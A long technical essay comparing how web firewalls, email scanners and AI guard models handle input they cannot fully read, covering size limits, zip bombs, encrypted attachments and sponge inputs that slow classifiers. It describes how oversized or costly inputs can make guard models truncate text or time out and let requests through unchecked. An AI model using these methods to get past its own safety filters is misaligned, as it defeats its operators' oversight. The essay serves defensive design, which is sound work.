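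AWS advises most sites to block all over-long requests and then make exceptions. A ready-made rule in its core set blocks bodies over 8 KB. To exempt an upload page, the operator changes that rule so that it only labels such requests, then adds a second rule that blocks labeled requests unless they are going to the upload address. AWS's other rules still check the part of the upload that the firewall can read. Customers found the instructions hard to follow, and one commenter gave up and put a rule allowing the upload ahead of the whole core set. This is simpler, but none of the core rules then check the upload. AWS's method still leaves the end of a long upload unchecked, but only at one address, where the operator can check files by other means.

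### Rejecting a request or reading part of it

ModSecurity, an open-source firewall engine, has two limits on the size of a request body (*Have you ever wondered what exactly the request body limits mean*, ModSecurity, 2026). The first covers the entire body and is 12.5 MB in the recommended configuration. The second, 128 KB, covers everything except the contents of uploaded files. JSON, the format in which most programs send requests to each other, isn't a file upload, so the 128 KB limit applies to it whatever the operator sets the first limit to.

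If a body exceeds the first limit, ModSecurity by default rejects it with error 413 (request too large). If the operator chooses "ProcessPartial" instead, the engine inspects the body up to the limit and ignores the rest. The project demonstrated this with a 400-byte limit, three small files, and a rule that looks for the word "attack" in uploaded files. The rule fired when the file containing the word came first, but when that file came last, the log recorded only that the body was too long.

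The demonstration has two problems. The second command, as printed, lacks the @ sign that tells the sending program to attach the third file, so it would have sent the file's name instead of its contents. The two requests also differ in size, 671 bytes against 780, though only the order of the files should have changed. But according to the project's manual, the firewall does behave this way, which is not ideal because attackers might use it for evasion.

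This option exists to support monitoring. Operators often run a new firewall for a while in a mode that logs what it would have blocked but lets the traffic through, so that they can find false alarms before customers do. Refusing large requests during such a trial would disrupt the site. ModSecurity still has this problem with its second limit: a request that exceeds it gets a 413 error even in monitoring mode, and the developers are discussing a new setting to prevent that.

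ModSecurity has separate settings for its mode and for how it handles over-long bodies. An operator who chooses ProcessPartial for a trial and later switches the firewall to blocking must also change the body setting, or the firewall will inspect only the first part of over-long bodies on the live site. In Azure's firewall for Application Gateway, the mode determines how over-long requests are handled. Prevention mode blocks requests over the size limit, while detection mode reads up to the limit and ignores the rest. If a request declares a length above the file-upload limit, detection mode ignores the whole body and logs the request.

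Azure's firewall lets the operator set a limit on the size of the body it accepts and a separate limit on how much of the body it inspects. If the inspection limit is lower than the size limit, a body that falls between them passes in prevention mode with its end unread and no error. Microsoft acknowledges that a low inspection limit improves performance but may let malicious content through. Setting both limits to the same value, as Microsoft's sample configuration does at 128 KB, closes this gap. The operator can also turn off the size limit, so that the firewall never rejects a body for its length. A custom rule that checks only headers can also let a request in before the firewall applies the size limit, because the firewall can run that rule without reading the body.

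### Cloudflare's attempt to close its gap

In early December 2025, security researchers disclosed a flaw in React Server Components, part of a popular toolkit for building websites. An attacker could run their own code on a site's server by sending it a specially built request. The flaw, CVE-2025-55182, had the maximum severity score of 10 and also affected Next.js, a widely used framework built on React. Cloudflare (2025) added rules to block such requests on 2 December and reported the next day that it hadn't yet seen anyone try the attack, but it still urged customers to update React.

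The rules could only work on text the firewall read. Next.js accepts bodies of up to 1 MB by default, but Cloudflare read only 128 KB for Enterprise customers and less for others, so even on the Enterprise plan about seven-eighths of a 1 MB request could go uninspected. On 5 December, Cloudflare's *Increased WAF payload limit for all plans* (2025) announced that the firewall would read up to 1 MB for all customers.

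Cloudflare (2025) described what went wrong in a report published the same day. The company introduced the larger buffer through a gradual deployment system. During the rollout, engineers noticed that an internal tool for testing firewall rules couldn't handle the new size. Customers' traffic didn't depend on the tool, so they turned it off. They made this change through a different system, which sends a new configuration to every server in the network within seconds.

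The tool ran its test rules through a main rule whose action was to "execute" another set of rules. Cloudflare had often used an emergency switch to disable rules that caused problems, but never on an "execute" rule. The switch correctly skipped the rule, but later code crashed when it tried to read the results that the rule would have produced. The bug had been in the code for years. From 08:47 to 09:12 UTC, visitors got an error page from sites that used both an older version of Cloudflare's proxy and its managed set of rules. These sites accounted for about 28% of the web traffic that Cloudflare served.

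The larger buffer did not itself cause the crash, and it is unclear how much haste contributed. The engineers followed standard procedure in using the switch. But they discovered the test tool's limit only after the rollout had begun, and they sent the fix for this small problem to every server at once, while releasing the main change in stages. Closing an inspection gap means changing the filter and everything else that depends on the size of its input, and in this case a minor dependent part brought down the service.

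The larger limit also caused a surge of false positives, harmless requests that the rules flagged as attacks. Cloudflare withdrew the increase for paying customers because of this, in a notice also dated 5 December. The surge was worst in two existing sets of rules. Cloudflare didn't publish a rate or explain the surge, but a plausible cause is that rules tuned on short request bodies were more likely to match longer ones by accident. Free customers kept the 1 MB limit because their false positives hadn't risen, so the free plan now inspects 125 times as much of a request body as the Professional plan. Paying customers can ask for 1 MB. Those who didn't ask were back on their earlier limits the same day, and some of them had been offline for 25 minutes.

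Cloudflare's planned remedies include failing open. If a configuration file is corrupt or out of range, the company wants its systems to log the error and either return to a known good state or pass traffic without scoring it, and it expects some services to let customers choose. Failing open is defensible here because visitors can't cause a faulty configuration file, but it would be dangerous for errors that a request can trigger, such as a crash while the firewall reads a malformed body. Two weeks later, Cloudflare grouped its work on preventing such outages under the name "Code Orange: Fail Small", which also covered a longer outage on 18 November.

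*CVE-2026-13762 and CVE-2026-13763* (2026), an AWS security bulletin, describes a gap in the company's own firewall. HTTP/2, a version of the protocol that browsers and servers use to communicate, can deliver a request body in several pieces called frames. An attacker could craft a request in several frames so that the firewall inspected only part of the body. AWS fixed this centrally for CloudFront, its content delivery network. For its load balancers, it added an option on 22 May, five weeks before the bulletin, that makes the firewall wait for enough of the body to arrive. AWS recommends the option for most uses, but the old behaviour remains the default because some applications need to answer before the sender has finished. This avoids breaking those applications, but load balancer customers who never read the bulletin still have the gap.

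### How far the comparison with AI filters holds

Firewalls and guard models share a basic fault in that the component behind them accepts more input than they read. An AI service that uses both can have this problem twice. A prompt of 200,000 tokens is about 800 KB of text. AWS WAF, which can protect Amazon's gateway for connecting AI agents to tools, would read 2% of that prompt by default and 8% at its highest setting. ModSecurity in its recommended configuration would refuse the prompt because it arrives as JSON and exceeds 128 KB.

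Web application firewalls and AI safety filters also share the problem of defaults that nobody chose. "Continue" in AWS WAF works much like the library setting that silently truncates a prompt to fit a guard model. Cloudflare's firewall records the full size of a body and sets a flag when it has read only part of it, but the flag has no effect until the customer writes a rule that blocks flagged requests. Similarly, Model Armor's "partial" status has no effect if the application ignores it. In both fields, inspecting more text also raises more false alarms. Chen and colleagues found this with chunked detection, and Cloudflare found it within hours on live traffic.

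A firewall rule that searches for a string finds it as reliably at byte 60,000 as at byte 60, so an operator can close the size gap by making the firewall inspect everything the site accepts. Some rules depend on the structure of the data, though, and truncation can impair these. For example, when Cloud Armor can't fully parse a JSON body, it may treat the whole body as one string. Guard models lose accuracy well before they reach their input limit, so matching that limit to what the application accepts solves only part of the problem.

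Refusing long input also disrupts a website less than an AI service. Most form submissions are short, and large uploads usually go to a few known addresses, so an operator can block requests over 8 KB at all other addresses. In a chat service, a 100-page contract arrives at the same address as a one-line question, and reading the contract may be what the customer is paying for. An AI operator therefore needs rejection rules that don't rely on the address.

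Website owners could also stop the attack by updating React. Once they had, it no longer mattered how much of a request Cloudflare read. Operators of AI services have no comparable update that reliably stops a main model from following instructions hidden in a document, so a gap in the filter matters for as long as the service runs.

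## What do email scanners do with attachments they cannot open?

Email operators can't separate uploads from ordinary traffic either. Contracts, invoices and malware all arrive in the same inbox, and the recipient may need the attachment more than the message. Many organisations run a mail gateway, a program that checks each message before it reaches the mailbox, and most gateways include an antivirus engine that inspects attachments. Vendors have known for at least two decades that some files can't be inspected, and they still disagree about what to do with them.

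### How a small attachment can exhaust a scanner

An antivirus engine compares a file's contents with signatures, which are patterns from known malware. Senders often pack files into an archive, such as a ZIP file, which compresses them. Compression rewrites the contents in a shorter form, so a signature that matches a malicious program won't match the compressed copy. The engine has to unpack the archive, and any archives inside it, before it can search the files.

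Repetitive data compresses so well that a tiny archive can unpack into an enormous file. The sender stores and sends only the archive, but whoever unpacks it needs the time and disk space for the full file. Security researchers call an archive designed to exploit this difference a decompression bomb, or zip bomb.

The best-known zip bomb, 42.zip, has been online since at least 2004. Slashdot's *The Most Clever 'Zip Bomb' Ever Made Explodes a 46MB File* gives its compression ratio as 106 billion to one, so each kilobyte expands to about 106 terabytes. It does this by nesting archives inside archives, so a scanner that stops after a few levels never unpacks most of the data.

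Fifield (2019), in *A better zip bomb*, showed that a zip bomb doesn't need nested archives. His 10 MB archive expands to 281 TB in one round of unpacking, a ratio of more than 28 million to one. A disk that writes 200 MB a second would need 16 days to store the result. The output grows with the square of the archive's size, and VICE's *The Most Clever ‘Zip Bomb’ Ever Made Explodes a 46MB File* reports that a 46 MB version expands to 4.5 petabytes. A limit on nesting does not stop these archives, and most ordinary ZIP programs can read them.

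In a note dated July 2019, quoted in the software forum thread *A better zip bomb*, Fifield advised developers to put external limits on time and other resources rather than try to recognise every known zip bomb. Such limits protect the scanner from any bomb, including new ones. But a file that exceeds them goes unexamined, and someone still has to decide whether to deliver it.

### What ClamAV does at its limits

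ClamAV is an open-source antivirus engine from Cisco that can run on mail servers. The table below lists limits from *clamd.conf(5)*, the manual for its settings. ClamAV can raise an alert when a file exceeds a limit, and the last column shows which limits appear in the manual's description of that alert.

| Limit | Default | Beyond the limit | Named for the alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of one file, including files inside an archive | 100 MB | ClamAV doesn't scan the file | Yes |
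| Total data per attachment | 400 MB | ClamAV scans up to this amount | Yes |
| Archives inside archives | 17 levels | ClamAV goes no deeper | Yes |
| Files in one archive | 10,000 | ClamAV scans no more of them | No |
| Time per scan | 2 minutes | The scan ends | No |
| Size of a web page (HTML file) | 40 MB | ClamAV doesn't scan the page | No |

The total counts every layer, so a 1 MB uncompressed archive that holds a 1 MB file uses 2 MB of the limit. ClamAV would read at most one part in 700,000 of Fifield's 281 TB. An honest sender can also exceed the limit. If a company sends its auditors a 20 MB archive of log files that unpacks to 450 MB, the layers total 470 MB, and ClamAV leaves at least 70 MB of the logs unread.

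ClamAV's manual warns that setting the size limits too high may cause "severe damage to the system". Even the default time limit of two minutes per file allows long delays. ClamAV scans up to ten files at once and queues up to 100, including those in progress, so a full queue would take 20 minutes to clear if every file reached the time limit.

When a program streams a file to ClamAV for scanning, ClamAV closes the connection after 100 MB. The manual also advises operators to set this limit to the largest attachment size their mail server accepts, so that any accepted attachment can be streamed in full. However, a 10 MB archive is under both limits and may still unpack to more than ClamAV will read.

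ClamAV's alert for exceeded limits is off by default. With it off, the mail server presumably gets the same result as for a harmless file, since ClamAV has found no virus. An operator who turns it on should test whether it covers the file count and time limits, which the manual leaves out.

### The difference between "clean" and "not fully scanned"

A "clean" result should mean that the antivirus engine examined all of a file's contents and matched no signature. "Not fully scanned" covers partial and skipped checks, where the engine matched no signature in the part it examined, whether that was 99% of the file or none of it.

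When an attachment exceeds a scanning limit, ClamAV reports it as if it were a virus, under a name that begins with "Heuristics.Limits.Exceeded". The mail server has to check that name to distinguish a large photo archive from a Trojan horse. If it treats every reported virus the same way, it will delete the photos, but if it ignores names that begin with "Heuristics", it will deliver the archive unscanned.

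An archive can also exceed a limit and contain known malware. By default, ClamAV holds "Heuristics" findings until the end of the scan and reports real malware instead if it finds any. The manual recommends keeping this default if the operator handles the two kinds of finding differently.

A gateway that runs two antivirus engines needs a rule for combining their results. If one engine returns "clean" and the other returns "unscannable", the first may have unpacked a format that the second doesn't support, or it may have failed to scan the contents at all. To interpret "clean", the gateway needs to know how much of the attachment the engine scanned, and the same is true of a guard model's "allow" and the input it was given.

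### Encrypted attachments

With more memory and time, a scanner could finish most large archives, but it still couldn't read one encrypted with a strong password. *Encrypted Messages*, part of Forcepoint's product documentation, explains that the service can't analyse the contents because it doesn't know the password. The recipient, who does know it, can open the file in seconds.

Honest senders encrypt files to keep others from reading them, which also makes the files hard to scan. Microsoft's *MDO Encrypted email attachment protection* (2026), a notice to customers, acknowledges that organisations commonly share sensitive information this way. Some encrypted files aren't meant to be secret. In *Safe attachments and encrypted or password protected attachments*, a Microsoft forum thread started by Dan_Snape (2022), a participant pointed out that a password protecting a few spreadsheet cells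 from editing can count as encryption. A rule against encrypted attachments may therefore block ordinary spreadsheets such as budget templates.

Some scanners look for the password. According to Check Point's *Password Protected Attachments Protection*, its email product searches the body of the message, among other techniques, and scans the file if it finds the password there. Trend Micro also searches the subject line and attachment names, and tries a list of passwords that the customer supplies. For files in SharePoint, OneDrive and Teams, Microsoft tries a list of known passwords and patterns.

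A stranger who emails a malicious password-protected archive must also give the recipient the password, often in the same message because they have no other contact. Searching the message for the password can therefore catch some attacks. It fails when the sender gives the password another way, such as by phone, as a careful honest sender would.

### Deliver, warn, strip, quarantine or reject

A gateway that can't find an attachment's password has several options, and almost every one is the default in some product. Microsoft Defender, a paid security service for Microsoft 365, has a feature called Safe Attachments that opens each attachment in an isolated virtual machine and watches for harmful behaviour. In July 2022, Dan_Snape asked how the feature handled encrypted files, having found nothing from Microsoft about it. Microsoft then added to its documentation that the message would be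 delivered and that "the recipient receives no warning that the file hasn't been scanned", which Dan_Snape quoted in the thread.

Four years later, Microsoft announced a setting, available to most customers from August 2026, that quarantines these messages. It is off by default, so organisations that do nothing presumably keep the earlier behaviour. If an administrator turns it on, the recipient can enter the attachment's password, and Microsoft opens the file in the virtual machine before releasing the message. Security administrators can release a message without the password, so its attachment may not have been inspected. In its notice, Microsoft also warns users never to enter their account or banking passwords, which is sensible because the feature gets people used to typing a password to receive an email.

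Google Workspace, a paid email and office service for organisations, has a setting for encrypted attachments. Google's *Advanced phishing and malware protection* lists three actions: leaving the message in the inbox with a warning, which is the default, moving it to the spam folder, or quarantining it. The setting covers only senders with no history on Gmail or a poor reputation, so it does not affect regular business partners but would presumably let through an archive from a partner's stolen account. Google displays the warning only in Gmail's web version, so a recipient who reads mail in another company's app gets the attachment with no warning.

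According to Broadcom's *Unscannable for other reasons*, the Symantec Messaging Gateway by default deletes messages that it can't scan for malware, and Broadcom advises against changing this. The page describes encryption as a separate cause, so the rule mainly covers files that exceed a limit or that the gateway fails to unpack. OPSWAT's gateway blocks encrypted attachments by default, and OPSWAT's *Email recipient guide* explains how a recipient can supply the password and have the quarantined email scanned again. Trend Micro's rule for password-protected ZIP files is also on by default, but its action is to "stamp" the message, which doesn't change how the gateway handles the attachment.

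| Product | Default for encrypted attachments | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Defender for Office 365 | Delivery, with the new quarantine setting off | Quarantine until someone supplies the password or an administrator releases the message |
| Google Workspace | Once the setting is on, delivery with a warning, for untrusted senders | Spam folder or quarantine |
| Trend Micro Email Security, ZIP files | Delivery with a stamp | Quarantine, deletion or a different recipient |
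| OPSWAT MetaDefender Email Gateway Security | Quarantine | Recipient supplies the password for a new scan |

Delivering the attachment without a warning fails open. Delivering it with a warning also fails open, but leaves the decision to the recipient, who may know whether to expect a file from that sender. The warning works only if people read it, and they will probably stop doing so in an office that receives encrypted payslips every month. Deleting the attachment fails closed, and the recipient can lose a contract without ever knowing it was sent. Another Broadcom product, Symantec Mail Security, reduces that problem by replacing the attachment with a text notice, so the recipient learns that the original was unscannable and what happened to it (Broadcom's *Configuring rules to address unscannable and encrypted files* shows the default wording).

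Removing the attachment until someone provides the password avoids much of this trade-off. Check Point's *Innovative Secured Handling of Password-Protected Attachments* describes a system that delivers the message at once, with a link in place of the file. The recipient clicks the link and enters the password, and the system scans the attachment before delivering it. Check Point promotes this as maximum security with no effect on productivity, which overstates it, because the recipient has an extra step and the scanner can still miss new malware. But the scanner can read the file, and the only people who can't receive it are those who couldn't have opened it anyway.

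Such a procedure works for email because email tolerates delay, whereas someone who uploads a report to a chatbot expects an answer in seconds. Microsoft says that Safe Attachments typically takes up to 15 minutes to scan a message, and lets customers deliver the text immediately, with placeholders for the attachments until the scan ends.

### Exceptions and who can use them

Almost every gateway lets administrators exempt some files, because a bank or a payroll firm may send encrypted documents daily. The safety of an exemption depends on whether a stranger can qualify for it. Barracuda's gateway can block, quarantine or ignore password-protected archives, Office files and PDFs. If it is set to "ignore", it neither inspects them nor acts on them. According to Barracuda's *Content Analysis* (2026), administrators can also exempt attachments by file name or type. The sender chooses the file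 name, so anyone who learns which name is exempt can use it.

Symantec Mail Security allows administrators to exempt trusted senders. This is harder to abuse if the gateway also checks that the message really comes from the sender's domain. Microsoft lets administrators exclude whole file types from its new quarantine. This is simple to manage, but anyone who can make a file of that type can use the exclusion. Barracuda also skips content filtering for recipients on an allow list, according to its *Attachment Filtering*, so anyone who writes to those addresses benefits from the exemption.

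Google's lists of approved senders can suppress warning banners but don't override a quarantine. This is a good design because a general exemption from spam filtering can't inadvertently cancel the quarantine.

### A file that scanners missed and nobody could open

The danger of an unscannable file depends on what the recipient's software can do with it. In March 2026, security researchers discussed a malformed archive called "Zombie ZIP", whose header gives a false description of the contents. Many antivirus products rely on the header, so they never unpack the contents properly. Malwarebytes' *Zombie ZIP method can fool antivirus during the first scan* (2026) reports that, about a week after the disclosure, around 60 of 63 common antivirus products missed malware hidden this way. Malwarebytes sells antivirus software, but Stevens (2026) also wrote in *Analyzing "Zombie Zip" Files (CVE-2026-0866)*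 that most engines miss it.

The finding is less serious than it first looked, because ordinary ZIP programs can't open the file either. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that publishes warnings about software flaws, had issued a warning on 9 March because it believed these programs could. Further tests showed that extracting the malware takes special software, which an attacker would first have to get onto the recipient's computer. CERT/CC's *Retraction of "Antivirus and Endpoint Detection and Response Archive Scanning Engines"* (2026), published on 24 March, concluded that the technique hides malicious content but doesn't cross a security boundary.

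The retraction still recommends that antivirus makers consider alerting customers to malformed headers. CERT/CC had contacted 29 vendors in January, but its page records a statement from only one, Cisco, which confirmed that ClamAV can't scan this type of file. Cisco called this a "hardening suggestion" to consider for future releases. The 60 misses show that the products detected no malware, but not whether each one reported "clean", an error or something else. The specific result is more useful to a gateway, because "could not unpack" gives it a reason to hold the message even though the product hasn't recognised the malware.

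Scanners can't read encrypted archives, but the intended recipient can. Google says its setting protects against attackers who exploit this, and Microsoft's 2026 notice describes the new quarantine as a way to reduce the risk from unscanned content. Neither page gives a number of attacks, so it is hard to estimate how much malware a default quarantine would stop, or to weigh that against the legitimate messages it would delay. Antivirus software on the recipient's computer can still scan the file after the recipient unlocks it.

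### Separate outcomes for separate causes

A scanner that can report only "clean" or "infected" has to misreport every file it can't read. Marking these files clean lets attackers through, and marking them infected produces false alarms that push administrators to switch the check off. With a third result, "unscannable", the gateway can report what happened and the organisation can decide how to respond.

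Several mail products also record why a scan failed. Symantec Messaging Gateway has one verdict for files that exceed a limit, another for files that its "Disarm" module can't process, and a third for all other failures, and it shows the name of the affected attachment where there is one. Microsoft lets administrators write email rules with separate conditions for password-protected attachments, file types that the rules can't read, and messages that the rules didn't finish inspecting. These conditions have no effect unless an administrator uses them in a rule. When the rules search for particular words, they read only the first 2 MB of text from each attachment. The descriptions of the three conditions don't mention text beyond that point, so an administrator who wants to block a phrase in very long documents can't assume that any of these conditions would detect a partial search.

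The right remedy depends on why the scan failed. If it timed out because the server was busy, the gateway can hold the message and try again. An archive that exceeds a size limit can go to a separate machine with higher limits, where a decompression bomb would do less damage. Asking the recipient for the password works for an encrypted file but not for a malformed one. Rejecting a file that no ordinary program can open does almost no harm to honest users, since the recipient couldn't have read it.

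## How much can one input raise the cost of running a classifier?

Guard models can take very different amounts of time to check two messages of the same length, because processing time also depends on what the text contains. A sponge input is one that makes a model use far more time or energy than an ordinary input of similar size. If a guard takes too long to check one, the service stops waiting and gets no verdict.

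### Why inputs of equal size can cost different amounts

Before a language model processes a text, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens using a fixed dictionary of common words and parts of words. A familiar word may take one token, while an unfamiliar one takes several. *Sponge Examples* (Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of "athazagoraphobia", a 16-letter word that takes four tokens when spelled correctly and seven with one letter mistyped.

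A text of 2,000 characters is about 500 tokens at the usual four characters per token, but it would be 2,000 tokens if every character took its own token. A guard that reads 512 tokens at a time would then need four checks instead of one, and a guard that reads the whole text at once would need up to 16 times as much attention computation. A program that measures length in characters can also fail to detect that a text exceeds the guard's token limit and send it anyway.

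Output length can vary much more. A model that writes an answer produces one token at a time, and each token takes another pass through the network, so a ten-word question can lead to ten tokens of output or thousands. A guard that returns only a label doesn't have this problem.

The third source of variation is the hardware. Neural networks consist mostly of multiplications, and in many networks a step called ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Some chips save time and energy by skipping multiplications by zero, so an input that leaves fewer zeros (lower activation sparsity) takes more of both to process. *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning* (Cinà, Demontis and colleagues, 2022) cites a measurement that 44% of a network's operations involve a zero on average. An early chip design that skipped them processed 37% more inputs in the same time and used half the energy. An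 input that left no zeros would only remove that saving, so this effect has an upper limit.

Filters that search for patterns instead of running a neural network are also slow on certain inputs, as the makers of network intrusion detectors found.

### The first sponge inputs

Shumailov and colleagues tested how large these differences could get. They used an automated search that kept whichever inputs took the most time or energy, and tried it for an attacker who knew everything about the model, one who could only send inputs and time the replies, and one who had to reuse inputs made for a different model. They measured the results on an ordinary processor, a graphics chip (GPU), and a simulated chip that skips zeros.

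The table shows how much more energy the graphics chip used on the attack inputs than on ordinary text of the same length, when the attacker knew the model. The first three tasks use RoBERTa, a language model often used as the base for classifiers. The inputs are 50 characters long for those tasks and 15 for translation.

| Task | Time, random characters | Time, sponge input | Energy, sponge input |
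|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a sentence is grammatical | 1.2× | 1.3× | 2.1× |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 1.3× | 1.3× | 2.2× |
| Working out what a pronoun refers to | 10.2× | 20.6× | 26.6× |
| Translation, English to French | 2.5× | 3.9× | 4.3× |
| Translation, English to German (2016 system) | 1.5× | 24.2× | 27.8× |
| Translation, English to German (2018 system) | 1.2× | 26.5× | 30.8× |
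| Translation, English to Russian | 2.5× | 22.9× | 26.4× |

The paper labels these times as milliseconds, but they must be seconds, because otherwise the reported energy would require the chip to draw about 95 kilowatts. The error doesn't affect the ratios.

The first two tasks are closest to what a label-only guard does. On these, the search did almost no better than random characters, and time rose by less than a third. In translation, random text used at most 2.5 times the resources of ordinary text, while most of the sponge inputs used more than 20 times as much, largely because they made the model write very long translations. But a system called a classifier can still slow down a lot. The pronoun task has short answers, yet its time rose twentyfold, possibly because the program checks several candidate nouns for each text.

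Inputs made to slow down one English-to-German translation system took it 43 times as long to process as ordinary text, but took three other translators only 1.6 to 3.3 times as long. An attacker who can't test inputs on the target therefore loses most of the effect.

The researchers then tested Microsoft's Azure Translator, a commercial service, without knowing anything about how it worked. They fixed the input at 50 characters, although the service accepted 10,000, and repeated the search four times. The slowest translations took about six seconds and ran to thousands of characters, while ordinary text took one millisecond on average. They reported the problem to Microsoft, and the two groups added sponge examples to MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems.

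The paper's reported 6,000-fold slowdown depends heavily on the one-millisecond baseline for ordinary text. The researchers' own graphics chip needed roughly 60 to 300 milliseconds to translate 15 characters of ordinary text. They also suspected that Azure stored earlier answers, because inputs that had been slow once often came back almost instantly later. If stored answers also sped up the ordinary text, the true slowdown factor is smaller. Six seconds is still a long time for 50 characters, and whether a program stops waiting depends on the absolute time. Each search for slow inputs covered 500 inputs over 50 rounds, or about 25,000 requests if the service processed every input afresh, and an operator who watches individual accounts could notice that much traffic.

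Shumailov and colleagues proposed that operators measure the time or energy ordinary inputs use and set a cut-off before releasing a model. An input that exceeds the cut-off gets an error message, which limits how much computing any one input can use. They noted that this is often enough against attacks that drain a battery, but that a self-driving car needs a fallback, such as slowing to a stop, for when its vision system produces no result in time.

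A safety filter is more like the car. The cut-off protects the computer that runs the filter, but each error leaves a request without a verdict, and a service that fails open then lets that request through. The paper doesn't discuss this consequence because it considers translators and image classifiers rather than safety filters.

### What later work found

Image classifiers were hard to slow down. They usually scale every picture to the same size and return a label, so the amount of work varies only with how many zeros the chip can skip during the computation. Shumailov and colleagues raised energy use by 1% to 3% on a simulated chip that skips zeros, and the differences on real graphics chips were too small to measure reliably. Ordinary photographs already used 71% to 87% of the energy that the simulated chip would need without skipping zeros. A picture that left no zeros to skip would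 therefore use 15% to 41% more energy than an ordinary photograph, depending on the network.

Müller and Quiring (2024), in *The Impact of Uniform Inputs on Activation Sparsity and Energy-Latency Attacks*, repeated the image experiments and got similar numbers of zeros. Their explanation is that flat, evenly coloured pictures produce values close to zero in the early layers, and a later adjustment tends to push these slightly above zero, where ReLU keeps them. In one network, 59% of the values were non-zero for ordinary photographs and 71% for nearly uniform images. The 100 photographs with the highest share of non-zero values in a standard collection reached 68%, so some inputs that need more computation occur without an attacker.

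An attacker can also tamper with the model itself. Cinà and colleagues introduced sponge poisoning, in which someone who controls part of a model's training makes it produce fewer zeros in its internal calculations on every later input. The model stays accurate, so checking accuracy alone would not reveal the attack. An operator who adopts a guard trained by somebody else should therefore time it on ordinary text before setting a timeout. *Energy-Latency Attacks to On-Device Neural Networks via Sponge Poisoning* (2023) extends the idea to models that run on the user's own device. The danger is mostly confined to chips that skip zeros, and the added time and energy again can't exceed what the chip saves by skipping them.

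The energy a spiking neural network uses depends much more directly on its input. Its units communicate by brief pulses, and the special chips that run it use almost no energy when there is no pulse. In *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs*, Raptis and Stratigopoulos (2026) tailored a disturbance to each input and multiplied the number of operations by 1.5 to 2.6 on three such networks, which still gave the same answer at least 98% of the time. One fixed disturbance applied to every input multiplied operations by only 1.09 to 1.24 and lowered accuracy by 6 to 10 percentage points. They estimated the energy from a published figure for each operation rather than measuring it on a chip.

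Their remarks on conventional networks are more useful for guard models. They argue that a dense network does essentially the same number of multiplications in a single pass for any input of a given size. Earlier attempts to slow such networks with one fixed disturbance succeeded only by exploiting an additional mechanism, such as a later step that sorts through detected objects or a rule that lets easy inputs leave the network early. A service that sends only doubtful texts to a larger guard has a similar rule, so the sender can influence how much computation each text takes.

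Much of this research also assumes that the attacker has full access to the model, which outsiders rarely have. *Energy-Latency Attacks* (2025), a survey, describes numerous attacks of this kind, each designed for a particular type of network or set of conditions. The largest factors therefore come from laboratory conditions, and the Azure test is the main exception here.

### One label or a written explanation

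Some guards return a label after a single pass, or write just one or two words. Others write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, which their makers expect to improve accuracy and give the operator an explanation. The compute a label-only guard uses depends mostly on the text's length in tokens, which the guard's context window limits. An operator can therefore find the worst case for one check by timing the guard on a full window. For a guard that writes out its reasoning, the compute also depends on how much it writes.

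*Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a guard that writes one token, allow or block. About 93% of its input is a fixed set of instructions, which the system processes once and reuses. At loads of 5 to 50 requests a second, half of its checks finished within about 25 milliseconds and nine in ten within about 61. The sender of a short text can do little to make such a guard use more compute.

Guards take longer when they write out their reasoning, but studies differ on how much longer. In *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026), a guard that reasons took 0.664 seconds per prompt on one data-centre chip, about ten times as long as a similar guard that doesn't (0.067 seconds). The paper also cites Sreedhar and colleagues (2025), who found that a guard took 2.7 times as long with unrestricted reasoning as with a label alone, and 1.35 times as long when its reasoning was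 limited to one sentence.

Na (2026), in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, found a gap of about 150 times between two guards that read both images and text. Na attributes the gap to the number of passes each guard makes. A guard that writes *n* tokens of reasoning before its verdict makes *n* + 1 passes, while a label-only guard makes one. With around 100 tokens of reasoning, the guard makes about 100 times as many passes, although each later pass can take less compute because the guard reuses earlier work. The two guards also differed in size and design, so reasoning may not explain the whole gap.

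Na also questions whether the extra time improves accuracy. The label-only guard had an F1 score of 77.3 for detecting harmful replies, slightly above the larger reasoning guard's 76.6. The reasoning guard did better on harmful prompts, with 78.7 against 75.9, mostly because of images. When Na had it write its reasoning again, the verdict changed for only 2.5% of texts, which suggests that the reasoning often has little effect on the verdict.

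Short answers do less well in other comparisons. *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* (2026) measured Llama Guard 3 at 3.7 tokens and 111 milliseconds per check, with an average F1 of 75.6. A guard that reasons in internal numbers instead of words reached 83.8 using 12.9 tokens. GuardReasoner, an earlier guard that writes out its reasoning, used 22 times as many tokens as that, which implies about 290 per verdict.

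*RealGuard* (2026) also moves the reasoning into internal numbers, and uses 82 to 167 times fewer tokens for it. Its three-billion-parameter version scored 94.05, compared with 93.97 for a GuardReasoner model of the same size. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) reports a 133-fold speed-up over a guard that writes out its reasoning when both process one text at a time and return only the decision, but a 23-fold speed-up when they process 50 together. Operators comparing published speed-ups therefore need to know how many texts each test ran at once.

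These studies all time guards on standard test texts, so they measure how long an ordinary check takes. Someone trying to slow a guard down would choose a different text, and for a guard that writes freely, an average of 290 tokens is a poor guide to the maximum.

### How a slow verdict becomes an error

Suppose a guard writes 50 tokens a second. An explanation and verdict of 200 tokens takes four seconds, which is slow but usable in an agent that works in the background. An input that makes the guard keep writing until it reaches its output cap of 4,000 tokens raises that to 80 seconds. If the service waits at most ten seconds, it stops waiting after 500 tokens. The guard writes its verdict last, so the program receives a timeout error and no verdict.

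The timeout limits how much guard time a request uses if the program also cancels the job. A cancelled check uses ten seconds, or 2.5 times the ordinary four, while one that runs on to the cap uses 20 times as much. Ten seconds would be far too long for a guard that normally answers in 0.067 seconds, because one request could then use 150 times the usual amount. Shumailov and colleagues advise deriving the cut-off from measurements of ordinary inputs, which helps here if the operator measures the guard itself and doesn't copy the timeout from the main model.

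A very tight time limit causes errors for honest users. At 50 tokens a second, an average verdict of 290 tokens takes 5.8 seconds, so a five-second timeout would fail many ordinary checks. A limit on output length can also cause errors, because a guard cut off mid-explanation may never reach its verdict. *From Shield to Target* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that an attacker can greatly slow reasoning guards, by up to 148 times in one agent system, and that a hard limit then either lets unchecked actions through or blocks legitimate ones.

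### How slowness spreads through a shared guard

When users share a guard, a slow check also holds up other people's requests. A standard formula from queueing theory gives the size of the delay for a guard that handles one request at a time, in order of arrival:

mean time per request = 1 / (service rate − arrival rate)

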